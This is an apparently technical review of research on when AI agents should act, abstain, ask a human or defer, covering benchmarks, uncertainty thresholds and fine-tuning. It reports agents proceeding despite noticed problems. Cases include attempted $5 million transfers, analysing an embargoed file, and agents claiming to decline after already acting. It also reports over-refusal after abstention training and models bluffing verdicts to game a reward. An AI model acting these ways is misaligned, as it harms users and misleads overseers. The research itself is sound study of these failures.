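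An agent passes a pair only if it acts on one version and abstains on the other. An agent that always acts or always refuses therefore scores zero, and one that chooses at random can expect at most 25 per cent. For tasks that change something, Liu and colleagues checked the log of tool calls to see whether the agent had made the change, and used a language model to judge whether its final message declined or asked for clarification. Stopping silently counts as a failure because it gives the user nothing to respond to.

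They tested 17 models. The average score was 45.7 per cent, and these five show the range:

| Model | Acted when it should | Abstained when it should | Both in the same pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.4% | 61.1% | 52.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| GPT-4o | 82.1% | 44.2% | 33.0% |

Of the 17 models, only Opus 4.7 did better at abstaining than at acting. It tied with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had nearly the opposite profile.

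Two abilities go into these scores: telling the two kinds of task apart, and setting a sensible cut-off between them. Liu and colleagues separate them with signal detection theory, a method that psychologists use to study perception. It starts from two rates, the share of should-abstain tasks on which the model abstains (hits) and the share of should-act tasks on which it abstains (false alarms). The measure of discrimination is

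d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A d′ of zero means that the model abstains equally often on both kinds of task.

Opus 4.7 had a hit rate of about 80 per cent and a false-alarm rate of about 19 per cent, for a d′ of 1.73. GPT-5.5 had rates of about 66 and 9 per cent, for a d′ of 1.78. GPT-5.5 was therefore about as good at telling the tasks apart but needed more evidence before it would stop. In the same analysis, DeepSeek's V4 Pro was hardly better at discriminating than the earlier V3.2 (a d′ of 1.32 against 1.27) but was much more inclined to act, which Liu and colleagues say is to be expected from training that rewards action.

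Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest d′, at 2.06. If the bell-curve assumption holds, a neutral cut-off would let it judge about 85 per cent of each kind of task correctly. It could do better on both kinds only by telling them apart more accurately.

Models passed 67 per cent of the pairs in which a necessary tool was missing, but only 28 per cent of those in which two pieces of evidence conflicted. Whether the problem was visible from the start or emerged during the task made no consistent difference. More worryingly, the stakes made little difference either. Models abstained correctly on 58.5 per cent of the tasks that involved changing something, such as sending an email, and on 61.8 per cent of those that only called for a report, although an agent should need more confidence to send an email than to write a report.

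When they should have abstained, the agents did so properly in 59.9 per cent of runs. In 17.8 per cent they took no harmful action but didn't say that anything was wrong, and in 19.7 per cent they went ahead as if nothing were wrong. In the remaining 2.6 per cent, or 115 runs, the agent declined the task or raised the problem in its final message, but in nearly all of these runs it had already carried out the action. GPT-5.1 did this in about one in ten of the tasks that involved changing something.

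Some agents avoided doing harm only by luck. Three models tried to transfer $5 million from a personal bank account, and the transfers failed only because the simulated account held less than $5,000.

Liu and colleagues also studied tasks in which the problem appears only in the result of a tool call. In 74 per cent of the failures on these tasks, the agent received that result but carried on. GPT-5.4, for example, noted that a file was confidential and under embargo, then wrote an analysis of it anyway. In another 23 per cent, the agent never looked in the right place.

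Each score has a margin of error of about 5.5 points, and scores also depend on the software that connects a model to its tools. With different software, Opus 4.7's score rose from 59.1 to 64.1 per cent, and that of the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 rose from 33.5 to 45.4 per cent.

### Asking for what is missing

Declining isn't much use when someone could supply the missing fact in a few seconds. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents ask for it. The researchers started with 300 tasks, half in software engineering and half in writing database queries, that leading models could mostly solve when given all the facts. Annotators then created three to five gaps in each task by removing information, making it ambiguous or adding a contradiction. For example, one database task involves counting "quick pit stops" without a definition of "quick".

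The agent can fill a gap only through a tool called ask_human. Another language model, Llama 3.3 70B, runs the tool using a list of the gaps and their answers. If the agent's question targets a gap, the tool returns the exact answer. Otherwise, it returns "irrelevant question". Tasks qualified for the benchmark only if the models used to check them passed at most 5 per cent of the time without the tool.

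Agents discover most gaps only after they start work. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database tasks and the ask_human tool but no access to the databases, the share of gaps it asked about fell from 61 to 11 per cent.

They score the questions with a measure called Ask-F1. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that target a real gap, and recall is the share of gaps that it asks about. Ask-F1 is their harmonic mean:

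Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On a task with five gaps, an agent that asks 50 questions, four of which each uncover a different gap, has a recall of 80 per cent but a precision of only 8 per cent, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5 per cent. An agent that uncovers the same four gaps with five questions has an Ask-F1 of 80 per cent. Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two, so an agent can't score well by asking about everything.

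Ask-F1 is a poor measure of how serious a mistake is, though. An agent that asks four good questions but misses the fifth gap scores 89 per cent, even though it fails the task. An agent that finds all five gaps and asks one useless question scores only slightly higher, at 91 per cent, when its mistake wastes just a few seconds of someone's time.

The results below also include pass@3, the share of tasks that a model solved in at least one of three attempts.

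| Model | Pass@3 with all facts | Pass@3 with ask_human | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Database queries** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| **Software engineering** | | | | | |
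| GPT-5.3 Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

The models failed in different ways. GPT-5.3 Codex asked an average of one question per database task, although each task had about four gaps. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 6.6, most of them irrelevant. Opus 4.6 was good at asking questions in database tasks but bad at it in software tasks. Trinh and colleagues suggest that models have learned so many common software patterns that they guess confidently instead of asking.

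Newer models do much better. On 5 December 2026, Meta's Muse Wonder led the ranking in Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* with 79.7 per cent, followed by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.3. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 65.3 per cent. Scale Labs doesn't label the scores, but they appear to be pass@3 across both kinds of task, since the figures for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3 Codex nearly match those Trinh and colleagues reported.

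Opus 4.6 scores 38.3 per cent in this ranking, compared with 24 per cent in the original paper, so the testing conditions have probably changed. Even so, Fable 5.2 scores twice as high as Opus 4.6 in the same ranking. Few of these tasks can be solved by guessing, so the best models must now be asking most of the necessary questions in at least one of their three attempts.

The newer models may also be asking many unnecessary questions, because pass@3 doesn't penalize them and the ranking doesn't report Ask-F1 for these models. Two thirds of the tasks are public, so developers could have trained on them. Developers may also have trained the newer models to ask for help in general, as Trinh and colleagues did with a smaller model using RL. The high scores therefore don't show that greater capability alone produces the skill. Liu and colleagues tested models from May 2026 or earlier, and scores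 on AgentAbstain may have risen since then too.

Unlike HiL-Bench, AgentAbstain measures how often an agent interrupts someone over a task that was complete to begin with. Every HiL-Bench task has gaps, so an agent that assumes something is missing is always right.

### Changing the prompt

The easiest way to change an agent's choices is to state the costs of errors and escalations in its prompt. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju did this with an error costing four times as much as an escalation, which makes it optimal to act only when accuracy is above 75 per cent. They counted how often the model escalated below that threshold and acted above it. They also tested the effect of letting the models reason longer before answering.

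| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Longer reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

For Qwen3.5-9B, neither change helped much alone. Reasoning improved its predictions but also made it escalate less, so it implemented too many doubtful predictions. Stating the costs gave it a reason to escalate, but it made little use of them without reasoning. GPT-5-mini benefited from each change separately, perhaps because it can still reason a little at its lowest setting.

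The figures for longer reasoning are less precise than the others because they come from 50 scenarios per condition instead of 250. The test was easier than an agent's real work because the hint supplied the chance of being right, so the model only had to compare that number with 75 per cent. Even so, Qwen3.5-9B chose wrongly about one time in five under the best conditions. It made almost no errors on this test after fine-tuning.

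An instruction can also urge caution without giving any numbers. Liu and colleagues added one of two such instructions to every AgentAbstain task. The mild one allowed the agent to ask or decline if something was unclear or impossible. The strong one told it to check for ambiguity, contradictions and missing tools, and forbade it to proceed if any check failed. The scores are for pairs in which the agent got both tasks right:

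| Model | No added instruction | Mild | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 40.1% | 55.6% | 62.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.9% | 47.8% | 58.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.1% | 55.5% | 51.2% |

The strong instruction raised Gemini 3 Flash's score above the best in the main test but made Opus 4.7 perform worse. Opus 4.7 correctly abstained more often (92.9 per cent, up from 79.0) but completed far fewer of the tasks it should have done (56.4 per cent, down from 76.1). Its d′ hardly changed, so the instruction had only moved its cut-off for abstaining, which was already about right.

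For the other two models, the strong instruction also raised d′ (from 1.49 to 1.90 for Gemini 3 Flash), so it helped them recognise problems as well as making them more careful. But Liu and colleagues wrote it knowing which kinds of problem the benchmark contains, and a developer who doesn't know what will go wrong should expect a smaller improvement. The mild instruction is closer to what such a developer might write. Whether it helps depends on the model's initial threshold, so it makes sense to measure that before asking an agent to be more cautious.

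### Putting the threshold outside the model

A prompt still leaves the decision to the model, but a separate program can instead measure the model's uncertainty at each step and decide when to defer. Piatrashyn and colleagues' ReDAct system uses this approach to pass a small model's uncertain steps to a larger model.

At each step, the small model writes out its reasoning and then proposes an action, such as opening a drawer. Language models produce text in short pieces called tokens and assign each a probability, which the program can use to calculate the model's uncertainty about the words in the action. Piatrashyn and colleagues tried three measures. Sequence probability is the product of the token probabilities, so an action with three tokens at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 scores 0.36. Perplexity corrects for length by inverting the geometric mean of those probabilities, here 0.71, to give 1.41,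 and a higher value means more uncertainty. Mean token entropy measures how widely the model spread its probability over the alternatives for each token, averaged across the action.

If the uncertainty is above the threshold, the program discards the proposal, and the larger model reasons about the step from scratch. The developer uses practice runs to set the threshold so that calls to the larger model fit a budget.

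To check the measures, Piatrashyn and colleagues recorded 2,411 steps by a small model on household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. They had GPT-5.2 label each step as right or wrong. When a wrong step and a right step were picked at random, the measures gave the wrong one higher uncertainty 68 to 71 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The same measures did less well on the model's written reasoning than on its actions, at 60 to 68 per cent.

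Perplexity is a fairly weak signal for when to defer, but a small model using it still matched a larger one while passing it only about 15 per cent of decisions. On 400 ALFWorld tasks, the small model, Qwen3-80B, succeeded 68 per cent of the time alone and 81 per cent of the time when it deferred to GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 alone succeeded 78 per cent of the time, which is not clearly different from 81 given the margins of error.

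Much of this gain had little to do with knowing when to defer. When the program handed steps to GPT-5.2 at random, with the same target number of calls, the success rate was 77 per cent. On navigation tasks in a second simulation, MiniGrid, random deferral raised success from about 86 to 93 per cent, and deferral based on perplexity raised it to 95. One likely reason is that more than a third of the small model's recorded steps were wrong, so steps chosen at random often needed help. An agent that rarely makes mistakes would gain much less from random deferral and would depend more on the quality of the uncertainty measure.

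The savings depend on the models' prices. If a step by the larger model costs ten times as much as one by the small model, then running the small model at every step and the larger one at 15 per cent of them costs a quarter as much as running the larger model at every step. This example assumes that tasks take the same number of steps either way.

The expert in these experiments is always a model, and the trade-off would be different with a person. The recorded tasks averaged about 24 steps, so an agent that deferred on 15 per cent of steps would interrupt the person between three and four times per task on average. Each time, the person would have to read what the agent had done so far before choosing a single action.

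ReDAct's threshold doesn't guarantee that the success rate or the number of calls will stay within set limits. *Think Short, Defer Smart, Act, and Repeat* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) provides such a guarantee for agents that run on small devices, such as household robots, and can call a larger model over the network. It also addresses overconfidence caused by long reasoning. A model often settles on an action well before it finishes reasoning, and continuing to reason may make it more confident in a bad choice. Its uncertainty then falls below the threshold, and the agent takes the bad action instead of deferring.

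The system has two thresholds. While the small model reasons, a simple classifier reads that model's internal activations and estimates whether it has settled on an action. Once the estimate passes the first threshold, the system stops the reasoning and extracts the action. If the action's perplexity exceeds the second threshold, the system calls the larger model.

The user sets a minimum average reward and a maximum share of steps that may go to the larger model. The system tries many pairs of thresholds on calibration tasks and keeps only the pairs that pass a statistical test for both limits. The test is stricter when there are more pairs, because one might otherwise pass by luck. In the experiments, the test ensured with at least 90 per cent probability that both limits would hold on average for new tasks of the same kind. The system used 43 to 65 per cent less reasoning than methods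 that only deferred on programming, multi-step questions and simulated household tasks.

The guarantee applies to averages, not to any single action, and no longer holds if the work changes. The limit on calls to the larger model was also generous, at 70 per cent of steps. If no pair of thresholds passes the tests, the system runs the small model alone and never defers. This keeps calls within the limit but removes any assurance about reward. For an agent that can spend money, deferring everything would be safer.

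### What a threshold needs, and what it can't do

With an external threshold, the developer doesn't have to train the model or collect the thousands of examples that training might take. But the program that applies the threshold needs the model's token probabilities, or in Farzaneh and Simeone's case its internal activations, and companies that offer models over the internet don't always provide them. The developer also needs calibration tasks that resemble the real work, and new ones whenever the model or the work changes. Once it is in use, a trained policy doesn't require probabilities, activations or calibration tasks.

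A developer without access to token probabilities could ask the agent to state its confidence instead. Lin and colleagues tested this with four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline based only on the number of steps taken. Averaging over all the steps also hid overconfidence late in a task, so a threshold that looks well calibrated overall may fail towards the end, when there is often more to lose.

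Unlike a single threshold, a trained policy can also choose between asking and deferring, put the right question to the right person, and take more care over a payment than over a search.

A more basic limitation of token probabilities is that they measure how sure the model is of what to write next. An agent that has overlooked a contradiction in the traveller's instructions may be almost certain that the next step is to cancel the flight, so its perplexity would be low. Perplexity could also have been low in many of the AgentAbstain failures, since the agents had usually seen the problem and carried on. Liu and colleagues did not record token probabilities for those runs, so it is unclear how many an external threshold would have stopped.

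## What does supervised fine-tuning teach on its own?

Unlike an external threshold, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changes the model's own tendency to defer. But SFT trains the model to imitate examples, so someone first has to decide whether acting or deferring was right in each one. Logs of past tasks seldom show this, because they record what an agent did but not whether it should have asked a human.

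Developers mostly get their training examples by letting the model attempt each case and labeling the case by whether the model succeeded, or by calculating which choice carries the smallest penalty and training the model to write out the calculation.

### Labelling cases by what the model gets right

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) introduced the best-known early method of this kind in *R-Tuning*. They asked a model every question in a training set once, then added "I am sure" after the correct answer if the model had been right and "I am unsure" if it had been wrong. They then fine-tuned the model on the result. A variant replaces the answer to each missed question with an expression of uncertainty, usually "I don't know" in later studies. Another variant needs no answer key. The researchers asked the model each question ten times and labeled the half of the questions with the most scattered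 answers as unsure.

A developer could do the same for a booking agent by running it on simulated requests, keeping its actions where they succeed and replacing them with a handoff to the clerk where they fail. *When2Call* (2025) takes a related approach, supplementing ordinary tool-calling data with examples of when not to call a tool.

Zhang and colleagues tested models with 3 to 13 billion parameters on questions that had false premises, invented concepts or no possible answer. The models refused 87 to 99 per cent of these questions after R-Tuning, but at most 35 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning. The researchers call refusal a "meta-skill" that carries over to new tasks. Their main evidence is that models trained with R-Tuning ranked their right answers above their wrong ones more reliably on a question set they had not trained on.

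The evidence for that claim was weaker than the name suggests. When models were trained on one dataset and tested on unfamiliar subjects from it, ordinary fine-tuning gave the better ranking in two of six comparisons. A high refusal rate on unanswerable questions also doesn't rule out over-refusal, since a model that refused every question would score 100 per cent.

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, reran R-Tuning on newer models. They trained on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and tested on that set and three others. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, with the last column calculated from the others:

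| Test questions | Method | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Right when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Prompt only | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% | 41% |
| | R-Tuning | 24.8% | 56.8% | 18.4% | 57% |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | Prompt only | 71.6% | 1.3% | 27.1% | 73% |
| | R-Tuning | 55.4% | 35.9% | 8.7% | 86% |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | Prompt only | 55.8% | 0.3% | 43.9% | 56% |
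| | R-Tuning | 27.9% | 65.6% | 6.5% | 81% |
| ARC-Challenge (multiple choice) | Prompt only | 81.7% | 0.3% | 18.0% | 82% |
| | R-Tuning | 10.3% | 87.8% | 1.9% | 84% |

On biomedical questions, the tuned model abstained often but chose well which questions to skip. On the multiple-choice questions, it abstained seven times out of eight and was hardly more accurate on the rest, so it chose which to skip little better than at random. If an error is penalized four times as heavily as an abstention (R = 4), R-Tuning lowers the total penalty per 100 biomedical questions from 176 to 92 but raises the penalty per 100 multiple-choice questions from 72 to 95. The new format probably did more harm than the new subject, because abstention transferred well to biomedicine.

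But a change in the subject or source of the questions can be enough to stop refusal training from improving accuracy. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, trained Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA with R-Tuning-style labels and tested it on Natural Questions. The model refused 57 per cent of the questions and answered 40 per cent of the rest correctly, the same accuracy as before training. Either it refused almost at random, or the training damaged its knowledge enough to cancel out the benefit of refusing. With the older Llama 2 7B, the same procedure raised accuracy on answered questions from 29 to 37 per cent.

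### Why the refusals spread too far

Zhu and colleagues trace over-refusal to two faults in the labels. First, questions that the model represents internally in nearly the same way often get opposite labels, because the model happened to get one right and the other wrong. Second, labels go out of date during training. After the researchers briefly fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on exam questions it already answered well, it improved on 69 per cent of the questions where it had given the right option less than a 50 per cent probability. A model can therefore be learning to say "I don't know" to a question it is becoming able to answer.

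Lucky guesses also make the training labels less reliable. An, Lou and colleagues (*Purging the Gray Zone*, 2026) trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's internal activations whether it would answer correctly. The predictions were not much better than chance close to the classifier's dividing line. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on only the quarter of examples farthest from the line. The model scored 77.6 out of 100 on a TriviaQA measure that combines success at answering with success at abstaining, compared with 73.2 when they used the nearest quarter. Plain R-Tuning scored 75.0, so cleaner labels helped only a little.

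Zhu and colleagues instead discard the missed questions on which the model improves during a trial round of training, and use the model's certainty to choose among the remaining examples. On exam questions, Llama 3 8B gave wrong answers 9.6 per cent of the time with this method, compared with 21.6 per cent with the usual labels. But right answers also fell, from 63.9 to 53.3 per cent. The model chose its refusals better, but it also refused more than twice as often, even though the method was meant to reduce over-refusal. *GRAIT* (2025) addresses the same problem by selecting and weighting examples according to their effect on the model's parameters.

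Even perfect labels of this kind imply a value for R, the number of times worse an error is than a deferral, whether or not the developer chose one. Suppose a model has a 60 per cent chance of being right on a certain kind of question, so that about 60 in every 100 such examples end in "I am sure" and 40 in "I am unsure". A model that learns these proportions exactly will say it is unsure 40 per cent of the time if it samples its replies, but will always say it is sure if it picks the likelier reply. Picking the likelier reply means saying "I am sure" whenever the chance of being right is above 50 per cent, which suits a user for whom R = 2. For R = 4, the developer would have to count every "unsure" example three times in training, which raises the threshold to 75 per cent.

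The mix of answers and refusals in the training set therefore strongly affects how often a model answers. An and colleagues kept the training set at 20,000 examples and varied the share with real answers. With a larger share, the model gave more right answers and more wrong ones. They conclude that this kind of fine-tuning can't eliminate both over-abstention and false answers. Zhu and colleagues used four refusals for every answer, which by itself pushes a model towards refusing.

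Training a model to refuse does not always cause over-refusal. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) covers models that answer questions about images. SFT and ORPO, a method that trains on pairs of better and worse responses, raised refusal to between 84 and 95 per cent when the necessary evidence was missing. None of the trained models refused any of 176 ordinary requests to describe an image, and the study detected no change in accuracy on a standard test. However, requests to describe an image are easy cases, unlike the borderline questions where labels go wrong. The models also often refused and answered in the same response, much as some agents in AgentAbstain raised a problem but carried out the action anyway.

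### Teaching the cost calculation

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju took the other approach and trained Qwen3.5-9B to calculate. Their training examples came from the hotel, loan and toxic-comment datasets, with several wordings of the cost statement and six cost ratios (2, 4, 8, 10, 20 and 50). Each prompt kept the hint about accuracy. Each response followed a template in which the model converted the accuracy from the hint to an error rate, multiplied it by the cost ratio and compared the result with 1, the cost of escalating.

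Suppose a model is given a loan application with a hint that lenders approved 91 per cent of similar applicants, and it predicts approval. The chance of error is 9 per cent. If the stated cost of an error is eight times that of an escalation, acting has an expected cost of 0.09 × 8 = 0.72. This is less than the cost of escalating, which is 1, so the model should act on its prediction. If the stated cost is 20 times that of an escalation, for the same application and prediction, the expected cost of acting is 1.8 and the model should escalate.

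The trained model made the lower-cost choice in 98.3 to 100 per cent of tests, depending on the dataset and wording. It scored 100 per cent on the film dataset, which DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju had left out of training. The only score below 100 was for hotel bookings with costs in dollars. They attribute it to a single boundary case in which acting and escalating cost the same, although 98.3 per cent of the 300 samples reported for each dataset would mean five errors. Either way, the mistake added no cost. The same model had reached only 79 per cent with the best prompt.

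This evidence is weaker than it looks because, as in the prompting tests, the hint supplies the one number that is hard to get. Success on an unfamiliar dataset would be much more surprising if the model had to judge its own chances. The tests also used the same six cost ratios as the training, so they don't show how the model would handle a ratio of 15, which would be easy for someone who had learned the arithmetic.

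DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested the model without the hint, using the original wording and two of the datasets. The model followed the template but invented an accuracy figure, usually between 75 and 85 per cent. Its arithmetic was still correct. It made the right choice 84.7 per cent of the time on hotel bookings and 84.0 per cent on loans, but only 48 to 68 per cent of the time when R was 4.

The overall figure of about 84 per cent flatters the model. Suppose it invents 80 per cent every time:

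| Cost ratio R | Calculated cost of acting | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 | Act |
| 4 | 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 | Act |
| 8 | 0.2 × 8 = 1.6 | Escalate |
| 10 | 0.2 × 10 = 2 | Escalate |
| 20 | 0.2 × 20 = 4 | Escalate |
| 50 | 0.2 × 50 = 10 | Escalate |

The choice now depends only on the cost ratio. This works well at the extremes, since acting is nearly always right when errors do little harm and escalating is nearly always right when they are very harmful. In between, where the right decision depends on how hard the case is, the model performs at or slightly above chance. Qwen3.5-9B learned a decision rule well from SFT, but it did not learn when it is likely to be wrong.

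### Teaching the missing number

SFT can also train a model to estimate its own accuracy. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B to give a numerical confidence with each answer. They sampled several answers to every training question and measured how often the most common one came up. The target confidence was how often answers with that level of agreement were right. If answers that nine out of ten samples agree on are right only 70 per cent of the time, the model learns to give a confidence of 70 per cent rather than 90.

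The table shows results for GPT-4.1-mini after training on exam questions, school mathematics and trivia. Discrimination is the chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

| Test questions | Discrimination before | After | Calibration error before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
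| School mathematics (in training) | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.06 |
| Common misconceptions (new) | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Medicine (new) | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Law (new) | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.20 |

This is the best evidence that such tuning transfers, since discrimination improved on all three new subjects. But the gains were much smaller than on familiar material, and calibration got worse on one subject. An average gap of 18 or 20 percentage points would also put many of an agent's cases on the wrong side of a 75 per cent threshold.

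Looking up the real accuracy was essential for calibration, because a model's answers can all agree and still be wrong. When Steyvers and colleagues used the raw level of agreement as the target instead, the calibration error on mathematics was 0.40 rather than 0.06, while discrimination hardly changed.

They also trained models to pick which of two questions they were more likely to get right. Training on these comparisons did not improve the models' numerical confidence estimates, and training on the estimates did not reliably improve the comparisons. Training on both tasks together improved GPT-4.1-mini's estimates and some of its comparisons on new subjects, but made Llama worse at comparing. Deferring is another use of the same self-knowledge, so a model that has learned to state its confidence may not use it to decide when to defer without examples of doing so.

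An obvious next step is to combine the two kinds of training, so that the model estimates its chance of being right and then does the cost calculation. The missing-hint test suggests that its decisions would be about as good as its estimates.

The wording of the prompt can matter too. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a model trained on prompts, half of which included an instruction to say "I don't know" when a question had no answer. Without the instruction, its accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero. The paper is mainly about RL, so the result may not apply to SFT alone, but it is a good reason to test a tuned agent with the prompts it will receive in deployment.

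### The limits of imitation

Some of the difficulty lies in what SFT minimises. For a prompt x and an example response made up of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the loss is

L = −Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where π is the probability the model gives to each token after the ones before it. As *RASFT* (2026) points out, this means imitating every token of the example with equal weight.

The fine-tuning loss doesn't account for how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose one example shows an agent deferring before it opens a doubtful file, where a mistake would do 0.5 units of harm, and another shows it deferring before it emails a doubtful address, where a mistake would do 20. If the model gives the decisive word a 50 per cent probability in both, each example adds 0.69 to the loss, although the second mistake would be 40 times as harmful. Worked harm calculations put the right choice into each example,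 but they don't make training emphasise the examples where mistakes would do the most harm. A developer can do that by repeating those examples or giving them more weight.

The way SFT treats long tasks is harder to fix, because it trains each step on the earlier steps in the example rather than the agent's own earlier steps. If every example shows an agent searching for seats before it cancels a flight, an agent that cancels first hasn't been trained on what to do next. The loss also doesn't connect the early cancellation to the traveller being stranded at the end.

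Supervised fine-tuning also shows the model only the expert's choice, so an example in which the agent defers doesn't show what would have happened if it had acted. *Agentic-DPO* (2026) tries to supply a comparison by sampling an action from the current agent at the same point in the task. If that action is plausible but wrong, the method trains the agent to prefer the expert's action. This still requires expert examples, but it targets mistakes the agent tends to make.

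Labels based on a model's own successes are also specific to that model. If a developer switches to a stronger model or gives the agent a better search tool, some of the old handoffs become unnecessary, and the agent has to attempt the cases again to find out which.

Further training can also remove the behaviour. When Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on correct answers alone, its abstention rate fell to zero on all four question sets, including Natural Questions, where it had been 6 per cent. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites similar findings by Kirichenko and colleagues. If a company teaches an agent to defer and later fine-tunes it on successful bookings, the second round of training could easily undo the first unless it includes some deferrals.

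## What does reinforcement learning teach on its own?

Reinforcement learning (RL) can make up for two weaknesses of imitation. The agent practises in situations that its own earlier choices created, and its reward can reflect the harm a mistake does or the time a question takes. But the agent learns when to defer only if deferring affects the reward.

### When only success counts

Most RL for reasoning rewards only right answers. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) measured how this changes how often a model answers "I don't know". They trained four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, using Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an RL method older than GRPO. A right answer earned a reward of 1, while a wrong answer or "I don't know" earned 0.

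They then gave the models problems that were unsolvable because information was missing or contradictory. All four refused less often than before training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, refused 30 per cent of unanswerable word problems before training and 8 per cent after. The paper calls this drop in refusals the hallucination tax.

The remedy was to replace 10 per cent of the training problems with unanswerable ones, on which only "I don't know" earned 1. In this table, the first figure in each pair is for ordinary RL and the second is for RL with the added problems:

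| Model | Refused unanswerable word problems | Refused unanswerable factual questions | Right on school mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% |

The result on factual questions is the most impressive, since the models had trained only on mathematics. But that test contained no answerable questions, so, as with R-Tuning, the high refusal rates don't rule out over-refusal. The smallest model hardly changed until 30 per cent of its training problems were unanswerable. When half the training problems were unanswerable, Llama's average accuracy on solvable problems fell from about 36 to 25 per cent.

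The reward also depends on whether a problem has an answer, so a model that can't solve a solvable problem gets no reward for admitting it. This training can teach an agent to notice missing information, which helps it decide when to ask, but doesn't reward it for handing over a well-specified task that is too hard for it. *Abstain-R1* (2026) also trains on unanswerable questions and rewards the model for explaining what is wrong with them. Abstention, the quality of the explanations and accuracy on answerable questions all improved during its RL stage.

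An agent can also learn to claim success when nobody checks. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) had models judge whether a Python function was correct. Answering "correct" always earned a reward b, while answering "buggy" earned r only if the model also supplied an input on which the function failed. If the model can find such an input with probability p, the honest answer on a buggy function earns p × r on average, so it earns more than falsely answering "correct" when p × r is greater than b.

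In tests on code, logic puzzles and school mathematics, no run that started above this threshold ended with the model nearly always taking the guaranteed reward. Six of the seven conditions also had a lower ratio at which every run ended that way. Slightly below the threshold, practice could prevent this outcome. Four runs on logic puzzles first drifted towards bluffing, then recovered as the model got better at supplying valid evidence. Four comparison runs rewarded the honest verdict at random, at the same average rate as at the start, so the model gained no reward by improving, and all four collapsed into bluffing.

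Rewarding the honest verdict too heavily also did harm. When p × r was three times b, two code models labeled about half of the correct programs as buggy. An agent rewarded too heavily for deferring would probably behave similarly, handing over work it could have done.

### Rewarding good questions

Trinh and colleagues, who built HiL-Bench, also used RL to teach a model to ask for missing facts. They trained one copy of Qwen3 32B on 120 database tasks and another on 120 software tasks, using LoRA, which adjusts only a small set of added parameters. They kept 30 tasks in each domain for testing.

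Ask-F1, the benchmark's measure of question quality, is hard to train on directly because it gives one number at the end of a long task. They replaced it with a reward that scores each question as the agent asks it:

reward = 0.3 × useful questions − 0.1 × useless questions + share of gaps found

A question is useful if it targets a real gap that the agent hasn't already filled. These three episodes all involve a task with four gaps:

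| Episode | Questions | Final share | Total reward | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks four questions, each filling a gap | 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 100% |
| Asks one good question, then guesses | 1 × 0.3 = 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 40% |
| Asks 20 questions, four of them useful | 1.2 − 16 × 0.1 = −0.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 33% |

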